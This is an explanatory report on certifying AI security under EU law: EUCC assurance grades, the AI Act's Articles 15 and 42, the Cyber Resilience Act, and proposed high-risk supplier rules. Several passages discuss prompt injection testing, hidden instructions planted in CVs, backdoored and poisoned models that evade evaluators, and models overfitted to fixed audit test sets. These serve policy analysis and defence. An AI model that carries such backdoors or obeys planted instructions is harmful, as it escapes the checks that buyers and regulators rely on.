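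The company can write these claims itself or adopt a protection profile, which is a set of requirements for one type of product. Profiles make products much easier to compare. Without one, two makers can both get certificates for their drives even if only one claimed protection against a thief who opens the case. Buyers can check what each maker claimed because an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), requires the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to publish the security target of every certified product.

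Next, the company hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the design documents and, where necessary, the source code. The laboratory checks that the security functions work, looks for ways around them and writes a report. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's evidence and decides whether to issue the certificate. EUCC does not allow companies to assess their own products.

A laboratory and a certification body can belong to the same group if they keep their procedures separate, according to ENISA's *Voices of EU Cybersecurity Certification* (2025), a collection of interviews and guidance. Laboratories must also keep consultancy separate from evaluation, so the testing company Applus+ split its staff into two teams. National authorities recheck at least 4% of certificates every year.

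### How strong an attacker the laboratory assumes

The Cybersecurity Act has three assurance levels (basic, substantial and high), but EUCC uses only substantial and high. These differ in how thoroughly the laboratory looks for weaknesses, which the Common Criteria grades from 1 to 5 under the code AVA_VAN (vulnerability assessment and vulnerability analysis).

| AVA_VAN grade | EUCC level | Strength of the assumed attacker | How the laboratory looks for weaknesses |
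|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Substantial | Basic | Searches public sources and tries what it finds |
| 2 | Substantial | Basic | Also analyses the design |
| 3 | High | Enhanced-basic | Also studies the implementation, such as source code |
| 4 | High | Moderate | Searches methodically |
| 5 | High | High | Searches methodically, assuming a very capable attacker |

The Common Criteria rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. An attack that takes experts a month with special equipment is beyond a basic attacker, but it can become feasible for one if somebody publishes a tool that automates it. A company can therefore ask for a new assessment even if its product hasn't changed.

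The "high" level covers a wide range. At grade 3 the assumed attacker is only slightly stronger than at grade 2, while at grade 5 the product must resist very skilled attackers with a lot of resources. Buyers should look for the grade number, which must appear next to the level on the EUCC label.

Grades 4 and 5 are normally available only for smart cards and similar devices, hardware with a protective casing (such as payment terminals), and a few products with a specially listed protection profile. A company that makes only software, including AI software, could therefore usually get certification only up to grade 3. Philippe Blot, deputy head of ENISA's certification unit, said in 2025 that the agency planned to set conditions for certifying software at the highest grade.

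### Keeping the certificate

A certificate lasts up to five years, or longer if the national authority agrees. During that time, the products the company sells under it must be "strictly identical" to the one the laboratory examined. The company must watch for newly discovered weaknesses, including in components it bought from others, and analyse each one. If a weakness affects the certificate, the company proposes a fix and the certification body reviews it. If an attacker of the assumed strength could exploit the weakness and there is no fix, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

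After a fix, the product is no longer identical to the certified version. If the change is minor, meaning it does not reduce the assurance, the company needs only a maintenance report. A major change requires a new evaluation by the laboratory. The 2025 amendment gives closing an exploitable weakness as an example of a major change. To avoid leaving customers exposed during the evaluation, a company can have its update procedure certified along with the product. It can then release a patch for a critical weakness immediately, as long as it sends the patch to the laboratory within five working days.

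The cost of certification depends partly on the country. Applus+ told ENISA that Spain's public certification body issues certificates at the high level free of charge, while in the Netherlands companies pay a fee to a private body. The laboratory's work is charged separately and costs more at higher assurance levels, because the company has to produce more documents and the laboratory has more to test. ENISA's executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, acknowledged that certification can seem complex and costly and that its immediate return is hard to calculate.

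### What ENISA found about AI

ENISA has studied whether its schemes could cover AI systems, starting from particular uses. One example comes from a talk by ENISA's Pascu (2024), in *European Approach to AI Cybersecurity*. A private clinic rents a cloud AI platform and trains a model on its patients' X-rays, age, gender and body mass. The clinic sells the resulting tool, which detects osteoporosis, to other clinics.

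No single certificate fits this arrangement well. A certificate for cloud services could cover the platform, but the European cloud scheme is still unfinished after a dispute over whether it should also consider foreign ownership. The tool is probably a medical device with its own legal requirements, and retraining may change it after an assessment. The buyers depend on both the clinic and a cloud company they have no contract with.

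Pascu (2025), in *AI and Cybersecurity*, presented preliminary results from the study. To cover AI, European certification would need:

- New security components. The Common Criteria has a catalogue of standard requirements from which makers build a security target, covering matters such as logins and encryption. AI needs additional ones, perhaps including a check on who can alter the training data.
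- Protection profiles for AI products. With a profile for X-ray tools, a hospital could compare two of them on the same requirements.
- Certificates that can be combined. EUCC already allows this in a simple form. One company certifies a chip, another builds a bank card on it, and the chip's laboratory shares its findings with the card's laboratory. ENISA wants to combine certificates from different schemes, so that the clinic could build on a certified cloud platform.
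- Standards for evaluating machine learning, organisational standards that cover threats to AI, and guidance on assessing the risks of particular AI systems.

Pascu called the results encouraging but stressed that this was a feasibility study, not a certification scheme. The evaluation standards are probably the hardest part, because laboratories would need an agreed way to test resistance to prompt injection.

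### Why resistance to prompt injection is hard to measure

The USB drive is relatively easy to assess. If it has a random six-digit PIN and erases itself after ten wrong guesses, a thief has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the PIN. The laboratory can work this out from the design, then check that the count of wrong guesses can't be reset.

No similar calculation exists for prompt injection. The laboratory can try attacks and count how many succeed, but even a low success rate may not be reassuring, because an attacker can usually try again. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming for simplicity that the attempts are independent.

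| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of attacks succeed, a laboratory would have to see about 3,000 attempts in a row fail. This result would apply only to attacks like the ones it tried. Real attackers improve wording that nearly worked instead of choosing attacks at random, and they share what they find. In 2024, Pascu listed reliable metrics and testing procedures among the issues that machine learning raises for security standards, and there is still no agreed rate at which a chatbot should pass.

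The rules on withdrawal make the problem worse. Suppose the maker of a customer-service chatbot claims in its security target that the chatbot resists prompt injection. If a customer finds a way to do it in an afternoon using only a web browser, even a basic attacker could do the same, so the chatbot would fail at the lowest grade. If it had already passed and the maker couldn't fix the weakness, it would lose its certificate. A sensible maker would therefore leave prompt injection out of the security target. The certificate would still be valid, but a buyer who didn't read the details might assume it covered the most obvious attack on a chatbot.

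The 2025 amendment helps somewhat by requiring the certification report to describe threats that the product's security functions do not counter, if those threats are relevant to potential users. Prompt injection is clearly relevant to someone buying a chatbot.

### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify

Common Criteria evaluation compares a product with a description of what it should do. The drive's maker can describe it completely enough for this purpose because the drive is either locked or unlocked, and only the right PIN unlocks it. A chatbot's maker can't list the right answer to every message, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible messages of just ten tokens.

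Like an AI model, ordinary software can receive an enormous number of inputs, but an evaluator can read its source code and see that it handles most of them in the same way. Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights how it will respond to an unusual message. A backdoor is the worst case, because an evaluator could do everything correctly and still miss it.

It is also unclear which failures count as security failures. If the X-ray tool overlooks osteoporosis in older men, someone may have poisoned the training data, or the clinic may have had few older male patients. The patient is harmed either way, but only poisoning is a security failure in the usual sense. Pascu raises this question in the slides without settling it, and notes that the study considered only cybersecurity. A laboratory would probably have to examine the quality of the data anyway to find out which explanation is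 right.

### Sixty versions in five years

An AI model updated monthly goes through 60 versions during a five-year certificate. If the laboratory examined only the first version, the other 59 differ from the certified product.

The maker could ask the certification body to treat each update as minor, but retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Somebody would have to show that the new version is no easier to manipulate than the old one, which would require much of the testing that classifying a change as minor is supposed to avoid. According to the amendment, several minor changes can also together amount to a major one.

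Re-evaluating every version would be slow as well as expensive. If each evaluation took four months, four newer versions would be out by the time the certificate arrived. Customers could use a certified model that was four months old or a current one without a certificate. The older model might well be less secure if the maker had improved resistance to attack in the meantime.

### Certifying the software around the model

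Under EUCC, the maker can avoid most of these evaluations by defining the target of evaluation to exclude the model and having its update procedure certified. It can then replace the model and report the change within five working days, and the certificate stays the same. The laboratory first has to verify that such updates can't affect the security of the part it examined.

A company could easily exploit this by advertising a certified AI product whose certificate covers only the login page. But it could also be the most useful way to certify an AI system today, if the maker chooses the right part. For the heating-parts firm whose chatbot can refund up to €50, the security target could claim that ordinary software enforces this limit, whatever the model requests. The laboratory could test this by replacing the model with a short program that always requests the largest possible refund. If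 the software blocks every request over €50, the result holds for all 60 versions of the model, including one with a backdoor.

The claims would need careful wording. A limit of €50 per refund doesn't prevent 100 fraudulent refunds in one night, which would cost the firm €5,000, so there should be a daily limit too. The software could also protect customers' records by giving the model access only to the logged-in customer's orders. But the software couldn't stop an attacker from making the chatbot give dangerous advice about a boiler, because the harm is in the text itself. For the X-ray tool, where the model's answer is the whole product, certifying the surrounding software would leave out most of what a hospital wants to know.

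### Continuous auditing

Another response to frequent updates is to test the system continuously. ETSI, the European standards body that published the British code, proposed a method for this in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026).

An organisation first collects the requirements that apply to its AI system, from laws, standards, customers or its own policies. It turns them into measurements that a computer can make, each with a threshold. Software then gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. If a result falls short, the organisation corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked. In a traditional audit, people do much of this work through interviews and document reviews during a fixed period.

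One of ETSI's examples is a support-ticket assistant that might leak personal data. A company could send each new version 3,000 test messages designed to extract a customer's address, and block the release if more than a set number succeeded. This would take hours instead of months. It would also catch a common failure, where an update improves a model's answers but makes the model easier to manipulate.

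The measurement problem remains with this method because someone still has to choose the attacks and the threshold. A company that makes these choices itself could set a lenient threshold, and one that uses the same 3,000 messages for years will gradually train its model to pass them. An outside auditor could reduce both problems by keeping some of the messages secret and replacing them regularly. ETSI allows self-assessment as well as outside assessment and certification, so a buyer needs to ask which one a company used.

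Automated evidence is also only as trustworthy as the machines that produce it. Someone with the kind of control that LiteLLM's attacker gained in October could make a bad release look good. Keeping the auditing software where developers cannot access it would make this much harder, but would require a second secure system. The method also takes considerable preparation, because an organisation has to set it up separately for each AI system, although it can reuse some of the work for similar systems.

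Continuous auditing has no official role in EUCC, which still requires a laboratory and a certification body. The AI Act does not require it either, but ETSI expects that future standards supporting European law probably will. Until then, a company could use continuous auditing to decide which of its 60 versions had changed enough to need a new evaluation.

### AI products and the shortage of evaluators

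EUCC doesn't exclude products that contain an AI model. The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity certification framework* lists biometric systems among the products the scheme covers, and modern face recognition relies on trained models. But a certificate for a face scanner at a border might cover how it stores people's photographs and leave out whether a printed mask can fool it. It is therefore more useful to check what each certificate in ENISA's public list covers than whether the product uses AI.

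EUCC's recommended protection profiles cover products such as passports, SIM cards, payment terminals and the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, but none is for AI products. The priorities for future schemes in the Commission's first work programme included digital identity wallets, industrial control systems and cryptography, but not AI. When ENISA asked Blot in 2025 about upcoming projects, he mentioned certifying organisations and whole systems but didn't mention AI. The Commission therefore does not appear to have requested an AI scheme, although ENISA could still extend the existing ones.

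Evaluators are scarce even without AI. ENISA wrote that the market already had some shortages of competent people. Roland Atoui, whose company Red Alert Labs became an EUCC laboratory, said finding certification bodies to work with took longer than expected because many weren't ready. He also had to assemble a team that knew cryptography, software, hardware, supply chains and vulnerability analysis. To evaluate chatbots, he would also need people who know how to attack models, and AI companies want to hire them too.

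Demand was also low in late 2025. Pierre-Jean Verrando, who runs the industry group for EUCC, saw a lot of curiosity but said real uptake was still to come, and Sweden's certification authority described the market as limited. Laboratories have little reason to train AI specialists when few companies want AI certificates, and companies won't plan to get one if no laboratory can do the work. The Swedish authority thought demand would grow if a certificate also helped companies comply with other EU laws, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

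### The reforms proposed in January 2026

In *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission proposed to replace the 2019 Cybersecurity Act and described implementation of its certification framework as "stalled". For example, the EU adopted the Act in April 2019 but did not publish the rules for the EUCC scheme until early 2024, and companies could not apply for certificates until February 2025.

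Cullen International, a firm that analyses regulation, reports that the proposal would require certification schemes to be developed within 12 months of a request from the Commission. It would also allow certification of a whole organisation's security, or "cyber posture". TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* explained that an organisation could use this certificate to show that it complies with NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law for important organisations. Certification would remain voluntary unless another law required it.

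The 12-month target is less ambitious than it sounds because, according to TechInformed, it applies to the candidate scheme that ENISA drafts, and ENISA's expert groups already aim to produce a first draft in 9 to 12 months. Much of the delay comes later, when member states give their opinions and the Commission turns the draft into law. Laboratories then need time to get accredited, for which the EUCC rules allowed about a year. If the Commission requested an AI scheme in January 2028 and ENISA met its deadline, the draft would be ready in January 2029. If the Commission then took six months to adopt the rules and laboratories had a year to prepare, companies could apply from mid-2030, by which time a model updated every month would have gone through 30 versions.

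A faster procedure could also do harm if it produced an AI scheme before anyone had agreed on how to measure resistance to attack. Laboratories would have to use whatever tests were available, and companies would train their models to pass them. It would be safer to start with the software that limits what a model can do, which laboratories largely know how to test, and add requirements for the model itself as methods improve. This would depend on regular revision, which Blot thinks gets too little weight in the current law. EUCC was first amended before it came into use, and by late 2025 ENISA was already working on a third amendment.

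The proposal would make ENISA responsible for maintaining schemes, which should help if the agency gets the staff. But it is not yet law. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported that at the end of November 2026, governments were still negotiating its most disputed part, the rules on high-risk suppliers.

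## Two legal routes to proving that a high-risk AI system is secure

From December 2027, Article 15 of the AI Act will require many of the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be cybersecure. A maker can prove compliance in its own way or use one of two simpler routes in Article 42. The first relies on a voluntary certificate under the Cybersecurity Act, and the second on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The certificate is of little use for AI so far, and services that run only online may not qualify for the second route.

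### What Article 15 requires

High-risk systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They have to resist outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components, for example by planting a backdoor in a model that other companies build on
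- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake, such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign
- confidentiality attacks, such as getting a model to repeat private records from its training data
- model flaws

The list does not name prompt injection, though prompt injection could count as an input designed to cause a mistake. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the list suits AI agents poorly, but that other parts of the act partly make up for this. Makers also have to assess foreseeable misuse and tell customers what level of cybersecurity to expect.

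### Which systems are high-risk

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for an AI system to become high-risk. First, a system is high-risk if it is a product such as a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment. Second, a system is high-risk if the act lists its use as sensitive. The listed uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment, but systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do a narrow procedural task, are exempt.

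Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, criticise the first way because whether the AI is high-risk depends on how risky the law already considered the product. Risks that come from the AI itself may therefore not count.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the first group. AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. They also moved machinery to a separate list, so Articles 15 and 42 no longer apply directly to AI safety components in factory machines. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

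### The certificate route

Under Article 42(2), authorities must presume that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate under a Cybersecurity Act scheme that is referenced in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers.

The only likely candidate is EUCC. Its rules appeared in the Official Journal in February 2024, but it is unclear whether the Commission must also list the scheme under the AI Act, as it does with standards. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, an official page with the current wording, names no scheme. A company would be unwise to rely on this route until the Commission settles the question.

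Coverage is the larger problem, because a certificate that leaves out the model is no evidence of protection against poisoned training data. The maker would still have to prove that protection separately.

### The Cyber Resilience Act route

Lawmakers added paragraph 3 to Article 42 in July 2026, but the rule itself is older. It comes from Article 12 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), and lawmakers repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. If a high-risk AI system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities must treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

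1. The product meets the act's security requirements. For example, it has secure default settings, controls who has access, protects data from tampering and has no known exploitable vulnerabilities.
2. The maker handles vulnerabilities properly. It keeps a list of software components, tests the product regularly and supplies security updates without delay.
3. The maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates that the product achieves the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

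*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) leaves the third condition out of its summary of the rule, which makes the shortcut look much more generous than it is. Under that condition, a maker must show that its system provides the protection required by Article 15 before authorities will treat the system as complying with Article 15. The shortcut mainly avoids duplicate paperwork, since one risk assessment, one technical file and one declaration can serve both laws. The maker must still prove accuracy and robustness separately.

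Some high-risk systems can't use this route. The European Union excluded medical devices and motor vehicles from the Cyber Resilience Act because they have their own rules, so the clinic's X-ray tool does not qualify if it is a medical device.

### Who does the assessment

The AI Act normally determines who assesses a system that falls under both laws. For most of the listed uses, makers assess their own systems before sale and need no outside check. The exceptions involve a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by a member state.

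| High-risk AI system | Who assesses its cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Used for a listed purpose other than biometrics, such as hiring | The maker |
| The same, but also an "important" product of class I, such as a network management system | The maker if it fully applies recognised standards or has a suitable certificate, otherwise a notified body |
| The same, but also an important product of class II, such as a firewall | A notified body, or a certification body where a suitable EU scheme exists |
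| Used for biometrics | The maker if it fully applies recognised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a toy | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The classes come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets stricter rules for products that protect other systems or could damage many of them. In the second and third rows, the outside assessor examines only cybersecurity, and the maker still assesses everything else the AI Act requires.

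### When the rules apply

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: requirements for listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements for products |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

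The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirmed that the reporting duty has taken effect. For nine days in December 2027, makers of systems for listed uses will have to meet Article 15 before the law behind the second shortcut fully applies. It is unclear whether a declaration made before then would count.

A company can avoid the problem by selling its first unit before 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market need not comply until their design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from redesigning existing products, but it also rewards those that rush a system to market in November 2027 and then change it as little as possible.

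### The unfinished standard

A harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law, would make Article 15 easier for makers to meet. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers. EN 304 223, the standard based on the British code, does not have this status under the AI Act.

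The standard meant to fill the gap, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026, and the German member, DIN (2026), accepted public comments until 15 July. At that time, publication was scheduled for 12 January 2027. Publication alone would not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must also publish a reference to the standard.

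The draft describes how to prevent, detect and respond to each of the attacks in Article 15. It also covers testing, including what testers should assume an attacker knows, and has a clause on the criteria for passing. This is more than EN 304 223 offers. However, the clause on threats to generative AI is only about a page long, which is short given that most chatbots and agents are built on this technology. Makers can also replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify it, so two products that follow the standard could have quite different protection.

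To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the final vote if the first consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they use this procedure here, companies will have more time to prepare, but the first version may contain mistakes that experts have already pointed out.

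The draft covers only threats specific to AI and leaves weaknesses in passwords, servers and ordinary software to other standards. The Cyber Resilience Act concentrates on those weaknesses. An attacker can exploit either kind of weakness, so a careful maker will need both sets of rules.

### A controller for water pumps

Suppose a company sells a controller for pumping stations, with an AI component that monitors the pressure and stops a pump before a pipe bursts. The AI component is high-risk because it is a safety component in the water supply. It would not be high-risk if it only scheduled the pumps to save electricity and its failure could not endanger anyone.

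The controller is a physical product that connects to a network, so the Cyber Resilience Act applies and the company can use the second shortcut. Industrial controllers are not on the list of important products, and a built-in firewall doesn't change this, because the classification depends on the product's core function. The company can therefore do the whole assessment itself.

The company's risk assessment should begin with ordinary attacks, such as someone stealing an engineer's password and switching off the alarm. To satisfy the third condition, it also has to cover attacks on the model. An attacker who controls a sensor might send readings that rise slowly enough to look normal, or feed false readings into the training data for months so that the model learns to ignore a dangerous pattern. The company could simulate 1,000 pressure surges with manipulated readings and record how many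 the component misses. It could also add a mechanical valve that opens at a fixed pressure whatever the model does.

Retraining is easier under the Cyber Resilience Act than under EUCC, where the product on sale must stay identical to the certified one. The Act requires the company to reassess compliance only after a substantial modification, such as an update that increases the cybersecurity risk. If the company retrains the model every three months, it can describe the retraining schedule in its first risk assessment and repeat the 1,000 simulations each time. If the new version misses more surges than the old one, the company should fix it before release.

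A company that makes emergency stops for factory robots couldn't use Article 42 directly, even if its AI component worked in a similar way, because its product falls under machinery law. The company would still have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act and could use some of the same evidence to meet the machinery rules.

### A recruitment service offered only online

Now suppose a company ranks job applicants for employers, who log in through a web browser. It rents the underlying language model from an AI company. The service is high-risk because it is used in hiring, but the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't apply. That law covers hardware and software products and any online processing they need to work, whereas this service is only a website and doesn't support any such product.

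The result could change if the company released a phone app for reading the rankings. The app would be a product, and the ranking service would be part of it, because the app could not show rankings without the service. An app that only let applicants upload CVs might not change the result, since uploading works without the ranking model. The rented model would probably still not be covered in either case, because the law excludes cloud services that another company designed on its own responsibility.

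Without an app, the company has to prove compliance with Article 15 directly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes among its compliance questions which thresholds would indicate an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The AI Act sets none, so the company has to choose and defend its own. It could first decide how many CVs containing hidden instructions would have to move up the ranking to block a release, then send the service 3,000 such CVs and count how many do.

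The company also needs help from its model supplier. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier will provide. Companies that fail to do so can be fined from the same date, under a change made in July 2026. The agreement could require the supplier to announce model updates in advance, so that the company can repeat its tests before employers rely on the new version.

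If the company is medium-sized or larger, the EU's NIS2 law may also require it to secure its own network. That would help against a stolen password but do little about an applicant who hides instructions in a CV.

The paperwork for the two companies differs as follows.

| | Pump controller | Online recruitment service |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | One assessment for both laws | Assessment under the AI Act |
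| Technical file | One file for both laws, with the design, test reports, list of software components and reasons for the length of support | File under the AI Act, with the design, test results and security measures |
| Declaration of conformity | One declaration, which must also demonstrate the protection required by Article 15 | Declaration under the AI Act |
| Registration | With the national authorities | In the EU database |
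| Reports after an attack | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours and a final report later | A report to the authorities if the incident is serious under the AI Act |
| Approval by an outside assessor | Not needed | Not needed |

Neither company has to submit its technical file before selling, but each must keep the file and hand it over if an authority asks. Registration comes before the signing of the declaration, according to *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025). Small companies can use simplified forms for the technical file.

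The 24-hour warning could be the most useful of these documents because it may let authorities alert other users while an attack is still under way. It covers attacks on the maker as well as on the product. One example in the Cyber Resilience Act is an attacker who puts malicious code into the channel for security updates, which is close to what happened to LiteLLM.

### Do general product rules miss attacks on models?

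One objection to the second shortcut is that lawmakers wrote the Cyber Resilience Act for products in general, from baby monitors to operating systems, so a maker might meet all of the Act's requirements and still leave the AI model exposed. Comparing those requirements with the attacks in Article 15 suggests that this risk is real.

| Attack in Article 15 | Closest general requirement | What could still go wrong |
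|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Protect data from unauthorised changes | Someone poisoned a web page before the maker collected it |
| Model poisoning | Check components from other suppliers | The model has a backdoor that no test triggers |
| Adversarial examples | Limit the ways into the product | The misleading input arrives through the normal channel |
| Confidentiality attacks | Encrypt data and control access | The model repeats private data to an authorised user |
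| Model flaws | Sell no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities | Nobody has found the flaw yet |

The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the objection. Recital 51 says that the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should take account of data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties alone, and the article on risk assessment doesn't mention these attacks. But the third condition is binding. A maker that ignores attacks on its model can't demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires, so it doesn't qualify for the shortcut. On paper, the objection therefore fails for high-risk systems. It is stronger for other AI products, such as an ordinary chatbot app, which only need the general risk assessment.

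The general requirements may even be too strict in one respect. The act defines a vulnerability as any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include prompt injection. Since prompt injection is well known in the field, the act, read literally, might ban any product whose language model reads text from strangers. But a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practice. The maker of the heating firm's chatbot could argue that a successful injection achieves little when ordinary software caps refunds at €50. This interpretation would encourage makers to put firm limits on what their models can do.

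Some evidence suggests that companies can fit AI threats into the act's framework. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a trial run with a security monitoring product that uses a language model to help respond to attacks. A team from the company Clone Systems and the University of Thessaly listed the product's risks and matched them with ordinary and AI-specific safeguards, then with the act's objectives. The trial shows that the paperwork is feasible, but matching a risk with a safeguard does not show that the safeguard works.

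Enforcement is the weaker part of the arrangement. The maker of the pump controller decides which attacks to test and whether the results are good enough, and an authority may never look at the file. The standard form for the declaration of conformity has fields for the product's name, the laws and standards it complies with and a signature, but none for showing protection against attacks on a model, apart from a space for additional information. The Commission has the power to add to the form as technology develops. It could require makers of high-risk AI to list the attacks they tested, the number of attempts and the share that succeeded. A water utility could then compare two controllers before buying one.

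## The proposed EU rules on high-risk suppliers

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would treat a supplier's origin as a risk separate from the security of its products. The rules would cover 18 sectors, including energy, transport, healthcare and cloud computing. European governments had already begun to treat origin this way for mobile networks, because a laboratory can test how secure a product is but not what its maker would do if a government ordered it to spy on its customers. The maker can also make a secure product harmful by sending out an update.

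### The 5G toolbox

The first common measure was the 5G toolbox of 2020. Member states, the Commission and ENISA assessed the risks to 5G networks, including the risk that a foreign government might interfere through a supplier. The NIS Cooperation Group, where national authorities coordinate on cybersecurity, then recommended countermeasures. According to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026), one core recommendation was to restrict or ban 5G equipment from high-risk suppliers. These are suppliers that a government distrusts because of who controls or could compel them, regardless of the quality of their products. In this case, they were mainly the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

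The toolbox was not binding, and governments used it unevenly. The European Commission wrote in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that most member states have laws that let them exclude high-risk suppliers but apply them differently, and that many 5G sites still use these suppliers' equipment. Operators built most 5G networks by adding new radio equipment to an existing 4G core, so a rule that covers only 5G equipment can leave them dependent on high-risk suppliers for the core. The Commission fears that the problem will carry over to 6G.

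Strict countries are also exposed to the choices of lenient ones, because national networks are interconnected. But the Commission still had to rely on persuasion. The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag* reports that the Commission reissued its recommendation on Huawei and ZTE in spring 2026.

### The dispute over the cloud certificate

Supplier origin caused more disagreement in certification. ENISA drafted a European certificate for cloud services (EUCS), which covers technical matters such as encryption and access control. France and some other governments also wanted the highest level to require that providers not be subject to foreign law. Their main concern was American law, which can oblige a company to hand over data it controls even if the servers are in Europe. An American cloud company could pass every technical test and still receive such an order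 for a European hospital's records.

Other governments, including the Netherlands, objected that this would shut out the largest cloud companies. The disagreement was partly about what a certificate is for. A laboratory can check whether a provider encrypts its data properly, but not whether a foreign court will demand the key. The Commission lists debates about data sovereignty among the reasons its certification schemes fell so far behind.

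The European Commission now wants certificates to cover only technical security, while the new supplier rules and a planned Cloud and AI Development Act would deal with foreign influence. It expects work on EUCS to resume on this basis. The separation would be incomplete, however, because a high-risk supplier could not hold any European cybersecurity certificate, and authorities would have to withdraw those it already had. A customer who noticed the withdrawal might wrongly conclude that the product had failed a test.

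### From risk assessment to ban

The Commission considered issuing more voluntary toolboxes or writing the 5G toolbox into law, but chose a broader system for all the sectors covered by NIS2. The system deals with "non-technical risk", which is roughly the likelihood that a foreign country will influence a supplier in a way that disrupts a service, compromises a product or leaks data.

The January text sets out these steps:

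1. The Commission or at least three member states ask the NIS Cooperation Group to assess a supply chain. Within six months, the group identifies the likely attackers, the weaknesses and the most important assets, and proposes countermeasures. If a significant threat requires action, the Commission can do the assessment itself after consulting governments.
2. The Commission identifies key assets. It considers whether they have "essential and sensitive functions", whether an incident could cause serious disruption or leak data, and whether only a few suppliers make them.
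3. If a country appears to pose a serious and structural risk, the Commission examines its laws and conduct and may designate it as a country of concern.
4. The Commission chooses measures for particular kinds of organisation, after considering the risk, the economic effects and whether other suppliers are available.
5. For a ban, the Commission investigates who owns and controls the relevant suppliers and publishes a list of those it considers high-risk. Suppliers can respond to its preliminary findings.

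The Commission would need to submit most of these decisions to a committee of national representatives, which could block them. Member states could also adopt stricter rules, so the proposal would reduce the differences between countries but not eliminate them.

The definition of a high-risk supplier is broad, covering any company established in a designated country, or controlled by that country, by a company there or by one of its nationals. A Berlin start-up whose majority owner is a citizen of a designated country would therefore count, even if she had lived in Germany for 20 years. She could ask for an exemption, and the Commission would have to decide within nine months. But she would need clear evidence that her safeguards ensured the "absence of any possible exercise of undue interference". Nobody can really prove that a government will never put pressure on a person, so the outcome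 would depend largely on how generously the Commission read this condition.

In exceptional circumstances, the Commission could also ban a single foreign-controlled supplier without designating its country. The supplier would have to pose a significant non-technical risk to economic or social activity in at least three member states. The ban would extend to companies that the supplier controls.

### Measures, fines and transition periods

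The Commission could impose much milder measures than a ban. Organisations that broke the rules would face fines of up to a fixed share of their worldwide annual turnover.

| Measure | Example | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A power company tells the authority who supplies its control software | 1% |
| Limits on data transfers and remote processing | A hospital stops sending scans to an AI service outside the EU | 2% |
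| Technical safeguards, checked by an outside auditor | A water company disables a supplier's remote access to its pumps | 2% |
| Limits on outsourcing, contracts and staff | Only vetted staff maintain an airport's scanners | 2% |
| Supplier diversity | A cloud company buys a critical component from two makers | 2% |
| Ban on listed suppliers | A mobile operator removes a listed supplier's equipment from its core network | 7% |

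A mobile operator with a turnover of €2 billion could face a €140 million fine for keeping banned equipment, and regulators could withdraw its right to use radio frequencies. The proposal sets no maximum fine for ignoring a ban on a supplier whose country has not been designated. Member states would have to set that penalty themselves, which could produce the kind of differences between countries that the Commission wants to remove.

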